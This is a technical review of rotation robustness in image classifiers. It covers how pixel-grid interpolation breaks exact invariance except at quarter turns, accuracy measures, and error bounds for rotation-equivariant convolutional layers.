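# Rotation robustness of image classifiers and the limits that pixel grids set on invariance

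## Images, rotations and what invariance means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple numerical operations with weights learned from labelled examples. A classifier is rotation-invariant if turning the picture never changes the label, and rotation-robust if turning it rarely does. A classifier can be highly accurate on upright pictures without having either property. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that small rotations and shifts alone could make well-trained networks mislabel many pictures that they otherwise classified correctly.

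In many fields, an image's orientation carries no information. A cell can settle on a microscope slide at any angle, and the top edge of an aerial photograph depends on the aircraft's heading. A doctor can photograph a mole with the camera held at any angle. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of handling rotation on three test sets, including HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion pictures. In other fields, images do have an upright orientation, but the camera is accidentally tilted by a few degrees.

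Invariance can also cause errors. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a digit classifier that is invariant to all rotations must give both the same label and will mislabel at least one of them. Similarly, rotating an arrow on a road sign by 90 degrees changes its meaning. Engstrom and colleagues limited their rotations to at most 30 degrees so that the rotated image would still resemble the original. A claim of invariance therefore means little unless it specifies a range of angles.

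### Pictures as functions and as grids

In mathematics, a greyscale picture is a function u that assigns a brightness u(z) to every point z in a region of the plane. A colour picture assigns three numbers to each point. A digital image has brightness values only at finitely many points of a square grid, the pixels. The draft textbook chapter *Resampling* describes these values as point measurements of an underlying continuous scene. Converting the scene to values on the grid is called discretisation.

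How much of the scene an image preserves depends on how fine the scene's detail is. A row of n samples can represent stripes of up to n/2 light-dark cycles, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. Finer stripes appear in the image as false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. For example, nine cycles spread over ten samples produce the same brightness values as a single cycle. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that aliasing rules out exact reconstruction, because the samples no longer determine which scene produced them.

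### Turning a grid of pixels

Rotating the continuous picture anticlockwise by θ about its centre moves each point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), when y points up. This is multiplication by the rotation matrix R(θ), with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The brightness of the rotated picture at each point z is the brightness of the original at R(−θ)z. The rotation loses no information, because rotating by −θ restores the original.

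On a grid, the obvious procedure is to push each pixel to its new position. It fails, because the new positions miss the grid and leave holes in the output. Software works the other way round. It goes through the output pixels one at a time, applies the inverse rotation to each, and reads the old image at the resulting source point (u, v):

u = x cos θ + y sin θ
v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Suppose an image with an odd number of pixels per side is rotated by 30 degrees about its central pixel. With positions measured from that pixel, the output pixel at (3, 1) corresponds to (3.10, −0.63) in the original image, where there is no pixel. Computing a value for that point from nearby pixels is called interpolation, and computing a whole new grid this way is called resampling.

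Nearest-neighbour interpolation rounds the source point to the closest pixel, here (3, −1), and copies it. Bilinear interpolation blends the four surrounding pixels. Let u₀ and v₀ be u and v rounded down, let s = u − u₀ and t = v − v₀ be the remainders, and let p(i, j) be the old pixel value at (i, j). Then

value = (1 − s)(1 − t) p(u₀, v₀) + s(1 − t) p(u₀ + 1, v₀) + (1 − s)t p(u₀, v₀ + 1) + st p(u₀ + 1, v₀ + 1).

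In the example, the four weights are 0.57, 0.06, 0.33 and 0.04. Bicubic interpolation uses a four-by-four block of pixels and takes its weights from a piecewise cubic curve. Some of those weights are negative, which keeps edges sharper but can leave faint halos beside them. "Bicubic" covers a family of such curves, so two programs that both offer it may produce different results.

The choice of rule can change the value of even a single pixel. Suppose the old pixel at (3, −1) is white (value 1) and everything around it is black (value 0). Nearest neighbour then gives the output pixel a value of 1, bilinear gives 0.57, and a common bicubic rule, the Keys function with parameter −½, gives 0.72.

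*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a trainable neural-network module that performs this look-up. Engstrom and colleagues used the same module, with its bilinear rule, to rotate their test images. Other studies use general-purpose libraries, whose defaults differ. PyTorch's *rotate* function uses the nearest-neighbour rule and keeps the image size. The equivalent function in SciPy, a library for scientific computing, fits cubic splines (smooth piecewise curves) and enlarges the canvas to fit the whole rotated image. If one researcher rotates a test set by 30 degrees with PyTorch's defaults and another does so with SciPy's, they will test their classifiers on different images.

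If the image keeps its size, some output pixels near the corners have their source outside the original image. By geometry, these make up 15 per cent of a square rotated by 30 degrees and 17 per cent at 45. A border fill rule sets their values. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, set them to zero, which gives black wedges. SciPy can also repeat the last pixel, mirror the image at its edge or wrap round to the opposite side. Thévenaz, Blu and Unser, in *Image Interpolation and Resampling*, generally prefer mirroring, because zeros create an abrupt jump at the border that was not in the original image.

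Thévenaz and colleagues also measured how interpolation degrades an image. They rotated a test image fifteen times by 24 degrees, a full circle, feeding each result into the next rotation, and compared the central part of the final image with the original. Perfect resampling would have returned the original. On the photograph Lena, long a standard test image, the signal-to-noise ratio was 18.6 decibels for nearest neighbour, 22.0 for bilinear, 28.2 for the Keys cubic and 32.0 for a cubic spline. At 22 decibels the typical error is about 8 per cent of the typical pixel value. The experiment involved no classifier, so resampling caused all of this damage. An image rotated only once suffers far less, because the loss builds up with each rotation. *Resampling* notes that rotating an image full circle in 360 small steps harms it more than doing so in ten large ones.

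When an image is rotated by 90 degrees, the source point for the pixel at (x, y) is (y, −x), which is also a pixel, so the software only rearranges values and has no corners to fill. Only multiples of 90 degrees place every source point on the grid. A rotation by any other angle is off-grid.

### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Write x for a picture, g for a transformation such as a turn by 90 degrees, gx for the transformed picture and f for the classifier. The classifier is invariant to a set of transformations if

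f(gx) = f(x)

for every picture x and every g in the set. The symbol f can stand for the final label or for the scores from which the network picks it. Invariant scores are the stricter demand, because scores can drift with the angle while the same label stays on top.

Equivariance asks for a matching change in place of no change:

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the transformation of the output that corresponds to g. A program that marks the edges in a photograph should be equivariant: turn the photograph and the map of edges should turn with it. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, write the definition with the same g on both sides. Gruver and colleagues let the two differ, and invariance then becomes the special case in which g′ does nothing.

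Equivariance is useful inside a classifier even though the label should be invariant. If the early layers e are equivariant and the last step p is unaffected by the orientation of its input, then p(e(gx)) = p(g′e(x)) = p(e(x)), so the whole chain is invariant. Much of the work on rotation-invariant networks follows this plan.

Both definitions are most useful when the transformations form a group, meaning that the set includes doing nothing, an inverse for each transformation, and the result of applying any two in succession. The four quarter turns form a group, and so do all the rotations of a continuous picture. The orbit of x is the set of pictures that the group can make from it. This orbit has at most four members under quarter turns and is a closed loop of infinitely many under continuous rotation. A picture and its rotated copy have the same orbit, so a classifier is invariant exactly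 when its answer depends only on the orbit, as Gandikota and colleagues observe. Their method picks one standard member of each orbit and classifies that.

Rotations of a scene satisfy these conditions, but off-grid rotations of its pixel image satisfy them only approximately. Fischer and colleagues stress that rotating an interpolated image back by the same angle does not restore the original, and that rotating by β and then by γ gives a different result from rotating once by β + γ.

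### The layers of a convolutional network

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often three by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. It repeats this with the same weights at every position. Sharing the weights makes the layer equivariant to shifts by whole pixels, apart from effects at the border, but does not make it equivariant to rotations. For example, a filter that responds to vertical edges will mostly miss them once a quarter turn has made them horizontal.

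The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. With a stride of 1, the feature map is about as large as the input. With a stride of 2, the layer skips every other position in both directions and keeps about a quarter of the values. Vision transformers, a newer family of networks that cut the image into square patches, also begin with a strided convolution.

A pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map, commonly two by two, with its largest or average value, and usually moves by a whole block at a time. A feature can therefore shift slightly within its block without changing the result. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that because the blocks are small, the network tolerates changes in position only after many layers, and the intermediate feature maps are not invariant to large transformations. Global average pooling, often the last step before the label, reduces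 an entire map to its mean, ignoring where in the map the values are. Striding and block pooling both discard samples, which can cause aliasing inside the network however good the input image is.

### Clean, average and worst-case accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unrotated test images that the classifier labels correctly. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all images and all tested angles. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier is right at every tested angle. An invented example with three images and four angles shows how far they can part:

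| Image | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | right | wrong | right |
| Ship | right | wrong | right | right |
| Frog | right | right | right | wrong |

Clean accuracy is 100 per cent and average accuracy is 75 per cent, or nine correct answers out of twelve. Worst-case accuracy is zero because the classifier gets each image wrong at one rotation. Unlike the average, worst-case accuracy depends on how the errors are spread over the images, not just how many there are. If all three errors had fallen on the cat, the average would still be 75 per cent, but worst-case accuracy would be 67 per cent.

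Worst-case accuracy also depends on which angles the experimenter tries, because adding angles can lower it but never raise it. Gandikota and colleagues tested the full circle in steps of one degree. Engstrom and colleagues tested 31 angles within 30 degrees of upright, each with 25 shifts. Their worst-case figures are not comparable, and neither test would detect a failure that occurs only between two tested angles.

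None of the three measures identifies the cause of an error. The network classified the ship in the table correctly when it was upright and incorrectly at 30 degrees. It may have learned to expect a level hull. But rotating the image also blurred it slightly and may have added black corners, and either change could have caused the error even if the hull had stayed level. A camera tilted by 30 degrees would have produced an image without that blur or those corners, and the network might have classified it correctly. The error on the frog at 90 degrees is easier to attribute to the network, because a quarter turn leaves every pixel value intact. For angles in between, we can't tell whether the classifier or the resampling caused an error until someone tests their effects separately.

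## Theory of the grid: why only quarter turns are exact

Rotating an image by a multiple of 90 degrees places every pixel exactly on a pixel position. No other rotation does this, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The symmetries of the grid

Let the pixels be the points with whole-number coordinates, and let the image turn about the pixel at the origin. A rotation by θ sends (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). If the rotation sends every pixel to a pixel, both of these numbers must be whole. Their squares add up to 1, so one of them is 1 or −1 and the other is 0. The angle must therefore be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All four rotations send pixels to pixels, because their matrices contain only 0, 1 and −1 and so turn whole numbers into whole numbers.

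The result is the same if the image has an even number of pixels per side, which puts its centre between four pixels. The step from a pixel to its right-hand neighbour is (1, 0). The rotation turns this step into (cos θ, sin θ), which must also lead from one pixel to another.

A different grid would help only slightly. Every point on a regular grid is a whole-number combination of two basic steps, so a rotation by θ that maps the grid onto itself has a whole-number matrix when written in those steps. The matrix's diagonal entries sum to 2 cos θ for any choice of steps, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. This allows only multiples of 60 and 90 degrees. A hexagonal grid has six exact rotations, the most of any regular grid in the plane.

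Some pixels also land on the grid at angles other than quarter turns. Rotating by the angle with cosine 4/5 and sine 3/5, about 36.87 degrees, sends (2, 1) exactly to (1, 2). One pixel in five lands on the grid, and the other four land 0.45 of a pixel from the nearest grid point.

Resampling an image by a fixed linear rule such as bilinear interpolation amounts to multiplying the list of its pixel values by a matrix. For a quarter turn, this is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row, as *Connection graph Laplacian methods can be made robust to noise* (2014) notes for exact rotations in general. For other angles, discretisation and rotation do not commute, so rotating a scene and then sampling it, as a tilted camera does, gives different values from sampling it and then rotating the samples, as image software does.

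The mathematics stays exact if one always rotates the continuous picture before converting it to pixels. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) does this by defining a rotated digital image as the result of rotating the continuous picture and then averaging it over each pixel's square. This definition requires the continuous picture, which a stored test set no longer contains.

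### Moving whole pixels

Interpolation blends pixel values. One might hope to avoid the damage by moving each pixel whole, to the grid point nearest its rotated position. Usually some pairs of pixels then land on the same point while other points receive nothing. Guihéneuf (2015), in *Discretizations of isometries*, gives the average share of grid points that receive a pixel, for angles from 0 to 90 degrees, as

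1 − (cos θ + sin θ − 1)².

A 30-degree rotation leaves 13 per cent of the points empty, and a 45-degree rotation leaves 17 per cent empty. Nearest-neighbour software avoids these holes by looking up a source pixel for each output pixel, but it then skips the same share of source pixels. At 45 degrees, away from the border, it never reads 17 per cent of the source pixels and reads another 17 per cent twice.

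At certain angles nothing is lost. Nouvel and Rémila (2004), in *Characterization of Bijective Discretized Rotations*, proved that between 0 and 45 degrees the rounded rotation is one-to-one exactly when its cosine and sine are, in either order,

(2k + 1)/(2k² + 2k + 1) and (2k² + 2k)/(2k² + 2k + 1)

for some positive whole number k. The first three cases are 36.87, 22.62 and 16.26 degrees.

Hannusch and Pethő (2021), in *Rotation on the digital plane*, reach a conflicting conclusion. They prove that a rotation followed by rounding down is never one-to-one except at quarter turns, and state that the same holds for rounding to the nearest point. The second statement is false at 36.87 degrees. At that angle, a rotated pixel has only five possible positions relative to its nearest grid point: exactly on it, or displaced by (0.2, 0.4), (−0.2, −0.4), (0.4, −0.2) or (−0.4, 0.2). These positions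 are at most 0.9 apart, so two pixels that rounded to the same point would also be at most 0.9 apart. But different pixels stay at least 1 apart when rotated, so no two can round to the same point. Rounding down, however, sends both (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 0).

Even at these lossless angles, rotating twice can move a pixel to a different place than rotating once by the total angle. Rotating the pixel at (3, 0) by 36.87 degrees moves it to (2.4, 1.8), which rounds to (2, 2). A second rotation moves it to (0.4, 2.8), which rounds to (0, 3). A single rotation by the full 73.74 degrees moves (3, 0) to (0.84, 2.88), which rounds to (1, 3). In *2D Bijective Rigid Rotation*, Breuils, Coeurjolly and Lachaud (2025) combine lossless reflections to approximate rotations and find the same effect. Two combinations with the same total angle can move pixels differently.

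The losses accumulate for most sequences of angles. Guihéneuf proved that the share of grid points still occupied falls towards zero as the rotations continue, provided the sequence is "generic", a technical condition that excludes special cases such as repeated quarter turns. In Guihéneuf's simulations, the share also seems to fall towards zero for angles drawn independently at random, but the theorem does not cover that case.

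### Two turns of 45 degrees

Bilinear interpolation fails in a different way, as a three-by-three image shows. The centre pixel is at (0, 0), the pixel to its right, (1, 0), has value 1, and all the other pixels, including the centre, are black. When a source point falls outside the image, the interpolation still uses any image pixels next to it and counts missing neighbours as 0 (black), as in Fischer and colleagues' formula.

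When an image is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, the pixel above the centre, (0, 1), takes its value from the source point (1, 0). Its new value is 1, and no information is lost.

Now turn the image by 45 degrees. The source point of the output pixel (x, y) is (0.707(x + y), 0.707(y − x)). Three output pixels draw on the bright one:

| Output pixel | Source point | Weights on the old pixels | New value |
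|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.414, 0) | 0.586 on (1, 0); 0.414 on (2, 0), outside the image | 0.586 |
| (1, 0) | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.207 on (1, 0); 0.500 on (1, −1); 0.207 on (0, −1); 0.086 on (0, 0) | 0.207 |
| (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.207 on (1, 0); 0.500 on (1, 1); 0.207 on (0, 1); 0.086 on (0, 0) | 0.207 |

The other six pixels are black. A second turn of 45 degrees should complete the quarter turn and put the value 1 at (0, 1). The source point for that pixel is again (0.707, 0.707), so the weights are those in the last row of the table, now applied to the blurred image:

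| Pixel read | Weight | Value after the first turn | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
| (1, 0) | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.043 |
| (0, 1) | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.043 |
| (0, 0) | 0.086 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.379. Most of the remaining brightness has spread to neighbouring pixels or left the image. The value at (0, 1) would be the same on an endless black grid, so the border does not explain why it is low. Turning the image back by 45 degrees instead of onward returns the bright pixel to its original place, also with the value 0.379.

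Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, turn this discrepancy into a general measure. Let w(q, j) be the weight that the interpolation rule gives to pixel j when it computes a value at the point q. For a transformation g, their measure Δ(g) is the largest value, over all points q and pixels j, of

| w(gq, j) − Σᵢ w(q, i) w(gi, j) |.

The first term is the value of the original image at gq. The sum is the value at q of an image that has already been resampled once. In the example, these values are 1 and 0.379, so Δ is at least 0.621 for a 45-degree turn with bilinear interpolation. For quarter turns about a pixel, Δ is zero.

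### Theorems that assume a group

A group action assigns a transformation of images to every member of a group, such that applying two transformations in succession equals applying their combination. Quarter turns of a pixel image satisfy this condition. *Lie Group Algebra Convolutional Filters* (2023) states that for some other angles the rotation of a function on a grid is undefined, because the result is no longer a function on that grid. Interpolation supplies a substitute, but interpolated rotations in general do not satisfy the condition.

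Many proofs of invariance assume that rotations compose exactly. Suppose a classifier averages a network's scores over eight copies of an image, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. If rotations composed exactly, turning the image by 45 degrees first would only reorder the eight copies, so the average would not change. With interpolation, some of the copies would be resampled twice, so the average can change.

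Choosing a standard member of each orbit has the same problem, because an image and its interpolated rotation no longer have the same orbit. Gandikota and colleagues derive a condition under which their method is invariant for continuous images, and note that on pixels it holds exactly only for multiples of 90 degrees.

A third case is randomised smoothing, which assigns an image the class predicted most often across many random rotations of it. Fischer and colleagues prove that this class stays the same over a range of angles if the rotations compose, because an initial rotation by γ then only shifts the distribution of random angles by γ. They call the same procedure a heuristic for interpolated rotations, and restore a guarantee only by bounding the interpolation error separately.

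Similarly, the theory of rotation-equivariant networks usually assumes continuous functions, as Walters, Li and Yu (2020) observe in *Trajectory Prediction Using Equivariant Continuous Convolution*. They add that rectangular grids suit shifts but not rotations, and warn that the resulting error can be large enough to cancel the practical advantage of an equivariant design. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) finds that its layers have zero error on continuous images but unavoidable error after discretisation. The theorems still hold for continuous images, but applying them to pixels requires a bound on the error.

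### Repeating one rotation

Requiring exact invariance despite this has a drastic consequence, which appears when we rotate an image by an off-grid angle and then keep rotating each result by the same angle. The image has an odd number of pixels per side, and each rotation uses bilinear interpolation, fills empty areas with black and leaves pixel values unrounded.

The centre pixel never changes, because its source point is itself. Every other new pixel is a weighted average of up to four old ones, with any missing pixels counted as black. Let p be the position of such a pixel and q its source point. Rotation preserves distances, so q is as far from the centre as p. Let s and t be the fractional parts of q's coordinates, as in the bilinear formula. Averaging the squared distances of the four old pixels from the centre, with their bilinear weights, gives

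|p|² + s(1 − s) + t(1 − t).

If q falls between pixels, this is more than |p|², so at least one of the old pixels with positive weight must lie farther out than p.

If q falls exactly on a pixel, no weight moves outward in that turn. This can happen at every turn only if the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. Only finitely many pixels lie at a given distance from the centre, so a point that landed on a pixel at every turn would eventually return to its starting place. The places it visited would be the corners of a regular polygon, and the only regular polygon with all its corners on a square grid is a square.

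So tracing a pixel's value back through enough rotations always moves part of the weight farther from the centre. Squared distances on the grid are whole numbers, so each increase in squared distance is at least 1. Because the image is finite, some of the weight leaves it after a limited number of turns and then counts as black. Each further round of turns removes some of the remaining off-centre weight, which shrinks towards zero. Only the weight that has reached the centre remains, because the centre pixel keeps its value in every rotation.

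The image therefore approaches a limit in which each pixel is the original centre value multiplied by a fixed number. These numbers depend on the angle and the image size but not on the original pixel values. For the three-by-three image and 45-degree turns, they are 1 at the centre, 0.293 at the four pixels beside it and 0.172 at the corners. The example with one bright pixel had a black centre, so it fades to black.

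Now let S be a continuous score, meaning that sufficiently small changes to the pixels change it as little as one likes. The scores of ordinary neural networks are continuous. If this rotation leaves S exactly unchanged for every image, then S has the same value for an image after any number of turns, and by continuity for the limit too. Two images with the same centre pixel have the same limit, so they have the same score. A continuous score that is exactly invariant to even one off-grid rotation can therefore depend only on the centre pixel.

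An image with an even number of pixels per side has no centre pixel to preserve. Every such image therefore fades to black, so an exactly invariant score must be the same for all of them.

Nearly the same restriction applies to invariant labels. All images with the same centre pixel must have the same label unless the top labels tie at the limit image. If one label has a clear lead there, it also has the highest score for all images close enough to the limit. Every image with that centre pixel gets that close after enough turns, and the turns don't change its label.

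The score stays poor even with a different border fill. With mirrored content, no weight is lost to black, but some still moves inward at each off-grid step until all of it collects at the centre. The picture is then uniformly the colour of the centre pixel.

The interpolation rule matters. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies values without averaging them, and on a three-by-three image a 45-degree turn moves the eight outer pixels one place round the ring. Bicubic interpolation has negative weights, so the argument about averages does not cover it.

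A classifier can still give ordinary images constant labels and nearly constant scores at every angle in a practical test, where each image is rotated once. The proof covers every possible image, including those resampled until they are nearly black. Rotation tests do not contain such images, and a classifier need not keep the original label for them. The proof also requires the score to stay exactly the same. If the score may change by 0.01 at each turn, it can change by 0.5 over fifty turns, which may be enough to separate a recognisable cat from the limit image. The proof therefore rules out only a useful network whose scores are exactly invariant for all pixel images under this kind of rotation.

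### When an off-grid rotation would be exact

The damage comes from how images are sampled and interpolated. It would disappear under ideal conditions, which require the scene to contain only detail coarser than the Nyquist limit of half a cycle per pixel.

Gruver and colleagues give the rule for patterns too fine for the grid. With f samples across the image, a pattern of n cycles appears to have r cycles, where r is the remainder of n divided by f. If r is more than f/2, the pattern appears to have r − f cycles instead. Nine cycles on ten samples therefore appear as 9 − 10 = −1, a false single cycle that runs in the opposite direction.

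Because of the minus sign, sliding the scene right by a hundredth of the image's width moves the false stripe in a new photograph left by nine hundredths. Shifting the old photograph in software by the same amount moves the stripe right by one hundredth.

Rotation causes a similar disagreement: turning the scene before sampling and turning the stored image give different results, and neither shows the true stripes. Turning the nine-cycle scene by 45 degrees gives it 6.4 cycles both across and down the image, which ten samples record as −3.6 in each direction. Turning the stored image by 45 degrees instead gives its one false cycle a frequency of 0.7 in each direction.

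Suppose instead that the scene is band-limited: in every direction, its stripes are coarser than the limit. Suppose also that the grid has no border. The sampling theorem then says that the pixel values p(i, j) determine the whole continuous picture:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) sinc(x − i) sinc(y − j),

where sinc(t) = sin(πt)/(πt), and sinc(0) = 1. Software could rebuild u from this formula, rotate it and sample it again without any error. Rotation changes the direction of the stripes but not their width, so the new picture is band-limited too and its samples again determine it completely. Two such rotations would compose exactly, and rotating back would restore every pixel.

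Real images violate all of these conditions to some degree. A sharp edge contains stripes of every fineness, so a scene with sharp edges is not band-limited unless the lens or sensor blurs it first. The band limit must also hold in every direction, because a square grid can hold diagonal stripes up to 1.41 times finer than any vertical ones. In the extreme case, a chessboard of single pixels turned by 45 degrees would have 0.71 cycles per pixel along an axis of the grid, where the limit is 0.5, so no interpolation rule can store the turned pattern on that grid.

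Every image file also has a border, which breaks the band limit too, because a picture that is black outside some rectangle, but not black everywhere, must contain arbitrarily high frequencies.

Ideal interpolation is impossible in practice because the sinc function extends forever, so each new value would depend on infinitely many pixels. Bilinear interpolation uses only the four nearest pixels. Where the source point falls halfway between two pixels in a row, bilinear interpolation averages them, which multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes with f cycles per pixel by cos(πf). Stripes that repeat every four pixels lose 29 per cent of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every two pixels vanish. Where the source point lands exactly on a pixel, nothing is lost, so the amount of blur varies across the image. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) describes the input of an off-grid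 test as "rotated and slightly damaged", with fine detail filtered out and the corners missing.

Even if the input were rotated perfectly, a convolutional network would not be exactly equivariant. Between its convolutions, the network applies a pointwise nonlinearity, which acts on each value separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. This step commutes with every rotation of a continuous picture and with quarter turns on a grid, but it also creates higher frequencies than its input had, as Gruver and colleagues explain. For example, squaring turns a wave of three cycles into one of six, plus a constant, and on a grid of ten samples, six cycles look the same as four.

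Once a nonlinearity creates frequencies too high for the grid, the samples no longer describe the continuous feature map correctly, and rotating them off the grid gives the wrong result. Gruver and colleagues mention a remedy from work on image generators, which is to enlarge the feature map before the nonlinearity and use a smoother function. The larger grid can represent some of the new frequencies. But a function with a sharp corner, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, produces infinitely many new frequencies, so some aliasing remains on any finite grid.

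## Theory of the network: error bounds for rotation-equivariant layers

A useful network's scores cannot be exactly invariant to interpolated off-grid rotations, but designers can still build layers whose features rotate with the image. These group-equivariant layers are exact for quarter turns. They have some error at other angles, and several research groups have proved upper bounds on it.

### One filter in four orientations

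An ordinary convolutional layer has to learn a separate filter for each edge direction. A group convolution learns one filter and applies it in several orientations. *PDO-eConvs* (Shen, He et al., 2020) traces the design to a 2016 paper by Cohen and Welling, whose networks use rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

One example is a three-by-three filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The layer makes four copies of it, turned anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. On a patch that is white (value 1) in the right column and black (value 0) elsewhere, the copies give 3, 0, −3 and 0. Turning the patch 90 degrees anticlockwise moves the white column to the top row, and the copies then give 0, 3, 0 and −3, which are the same numbers shifted one place, with the last moved to the front.

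The layer outputs four feature maps, arranged along an extra orientation axis. When the image rotates by a quarter turn, each map rotates with it and moves one place along this axis, with the last map returning to the front. In *Rotation Equivariant Arbitrary-scale Image Super-Resolution*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that rotating features means turning them in space and shifting them cyclically along the orientation axis.

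Later layers receive four maps instead of one image, so they have to combine directions as well as positions. A corner, for example, is a horizontal edge next to a vertical one. If F(a) is the incoming map with orientation a, the new map with orientation b is

F′(b) = Σₐ [w(a − b) turned by b] ∗ F(a).

Here a runs over the four angles, ∗ means sliding a filter over a map, and w(0), w(90), w(180) and w(270) are four learned filters. The filter used depends only on a − b, because the angle between two edges stays the same when the picture turns. An ordinary layer with four input maps and four output maps would need sixteen filters.

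The construction is exact because a quarter turn only rearranges the values in the image and the filter. Applying the turned filter to the turned patch multiplies the same pairs of numbers as before, so the sum of the products is the same. Pointwise nonlinearities also commute with quarter turns, so the argument holds through any number of layers, unless a stride selects a set of positions that a quarter turn does not map onto itself.

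At the end, the network takes the maximum or mean over the orientation axis, then the mean over all positions. These operations don't depend on the order of the values, so the final scores are the same for all four quarter turns. Pooling over orientation straight after the first layer would also give invariance, but it would discard each edge's direction and keep only its presence and position. The network could then easily confuse an L with two parallel strokes.

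This design does not guarantee invariance to a turn of 45 degrees. Suppose the filter measures the slope of the brightness in one direction. If the brightness rises most steeply in direction θ, with slope G, the copy with orientation b gives G cos(θ − b). The largest of the four values is G when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, but only 0.71G when θ is 45 degrees. With eight orientations the largest value is always at least 0.92G, and with 24 it is at least 0.99G. Adding orientations makes the pooled feature vary less with θ, but it requires turning the filter by angles that do not map the pixel grid onto itself.

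### Filters as continuous functions

A three-by-three block of weights is itself a small image, so turning it by 45 degrees causes the same trouble as turning a picture. The usual way round this is to learn a continuous function instead:

φ(z) = v₁φ₁(z) + v₂φ₂(z) + … + v_Kφ_K(z).

The functions φ₁ to φ_K are fixed and smooth, and the network learns the coefficients v₁ to v_K. To rotate the filter by an angle b, the software evaluates each φ_k at R(−b)z for every pixel position z. This requires no interpolation because the functions are defined everywhere.

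Steerable filters are a particularly convenient case. Any turned copy of a steerable filter is a weighted sum of a few fixed filters. The slope in direction α, for example, is cos α times the horizontal slope plus sin α times the vertical slope. Other steerable filters use patterns that repeat k times around a circle. If ψ is the angle around the circle, then

cos(k(ψ − α)) = cos(kα) cos(kψ) + sin(kα) sin(kψ),

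so two fixed patterns are enough for every α.

Shen and colleagues build each filter as a learned combination of nine terms, from the brightness itself up to a fourth-order derivative. The unrotated filter fits into three by three pixels, but its rotated copies need five by five because the corners of a rotated square stick out.

These layers are exactly equivariant on continuous images. A filter's output at a point is an integral over the plane, and rotating the image and filter together preserves area, so the integral keeps its value. On a pixel grid, the integral becomes a sum over grid points, and a rotation that moves points off the grid does not preserve that sum.

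Another weakness of circular patterns is that they alias when the filter is small, as Shen and colleagues point out. At the eight pixels around a centre, cos(6ψ) has the same values as cos(2ψ), so the layer treats a sixfold pattern as a twofold one and rotates it incorrectly.

### What a finer grid achieves

The proof in *PDO-eConvs* was the first to limit this error. Let the image be one unit wide with n pixels per side, so that the mesh size, the width of a pixel, is h = 1/n. For a layer e and any rotation g among its built-in orientations, Shen and colleagues prove that

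e(gx) = g′e(x) + O(h²),

where g′ is the matching turn and shift of the features. The symbol O(h²) stands for an error of at most a constant times h² when h is small.

The error bound is quadratic in the pixel spacing h because the layer approximates derivatives from pixel values. It estimates the horizontal slope of u at x as (u(x + h) − u(x − h))/2h, which for a smooth function differs from the true slope by about h²/6 times the third derivative. With true derivatives, filtering the rotated image and rotating the filtered image would give the same result. With the layer's estimates, each is within O(h²) of that result, so they are within O(h²) of each other.

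The table shows how halving h changes the relative error in the slope for a wave of brightness with one cycle across the image and for a wave with five.

| Pixels across | h | Error, one cycle | Error, five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 36% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.4% | 10% |

Halving the pixel width h divides the error by about four only once the pixels are small compared with the detail in the image. The single cycle shows this improvement at each halving, but with five cycles on ten pixels, which is the Nyquist limit, the estimated slope is zero everywhere.

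The theorem requires a smooth picture, with four continuous derivatives in the version for pixels, and a sharp edge does not meet this requirement. If an edge is one pixel wide at every resolution, halving the pixel spacing h doubles the edge's slope and quadruples its second derivative, which cancels the gain from the h² factor in the error bound. The feature maps are not smooth either, because a ReLU leaves a crease wherever a feature crosses zero.

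For the theorem, Shen and colleagues define a rotated image as samples of the rotated continuous picture, as if the camera had tilted. Their O(h²) bound therefore covers the layer's own error but not the interpolation error in a test image rotated by software.

### Angles between the built-in orientations

A network has many layers, and a camera can tilt by 20 degrees as easily as by 45. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration*, were the first to cover both complications. Their network f has N layers with ReLU between them, filters p pixels wide and t built-in orientations. They prove that for a rotation g by any angle,

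|f(gx) − g′f(x)| ≤ C₁h² + C₂ph/t.

The network restores damaged pictures, so its output is again an image and g′ is simply the same rotation.

The numbers C₁ and C₂ depend on how large and how steep the picture and the filters are. Let G₀ be the steepest slope in the picture. Let nᵢ₋₁ be the number of maps entering layer i, let Fᵢ be the largest value of that layer's filters, and let K be the product of nᵢ₋₁p²Fᵢ over all layers. With the definition of C₂ written out, and the image's longer side as the unit of length, the 1/t term becomes

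4πG₀K(1 + Nph)/t.

The 1 in the bracket is the width of the image, and it stays the same as h shrinks. Bringing the bound to zero at angles between the built-in ones therefore requires more orientations as well as more pixels.

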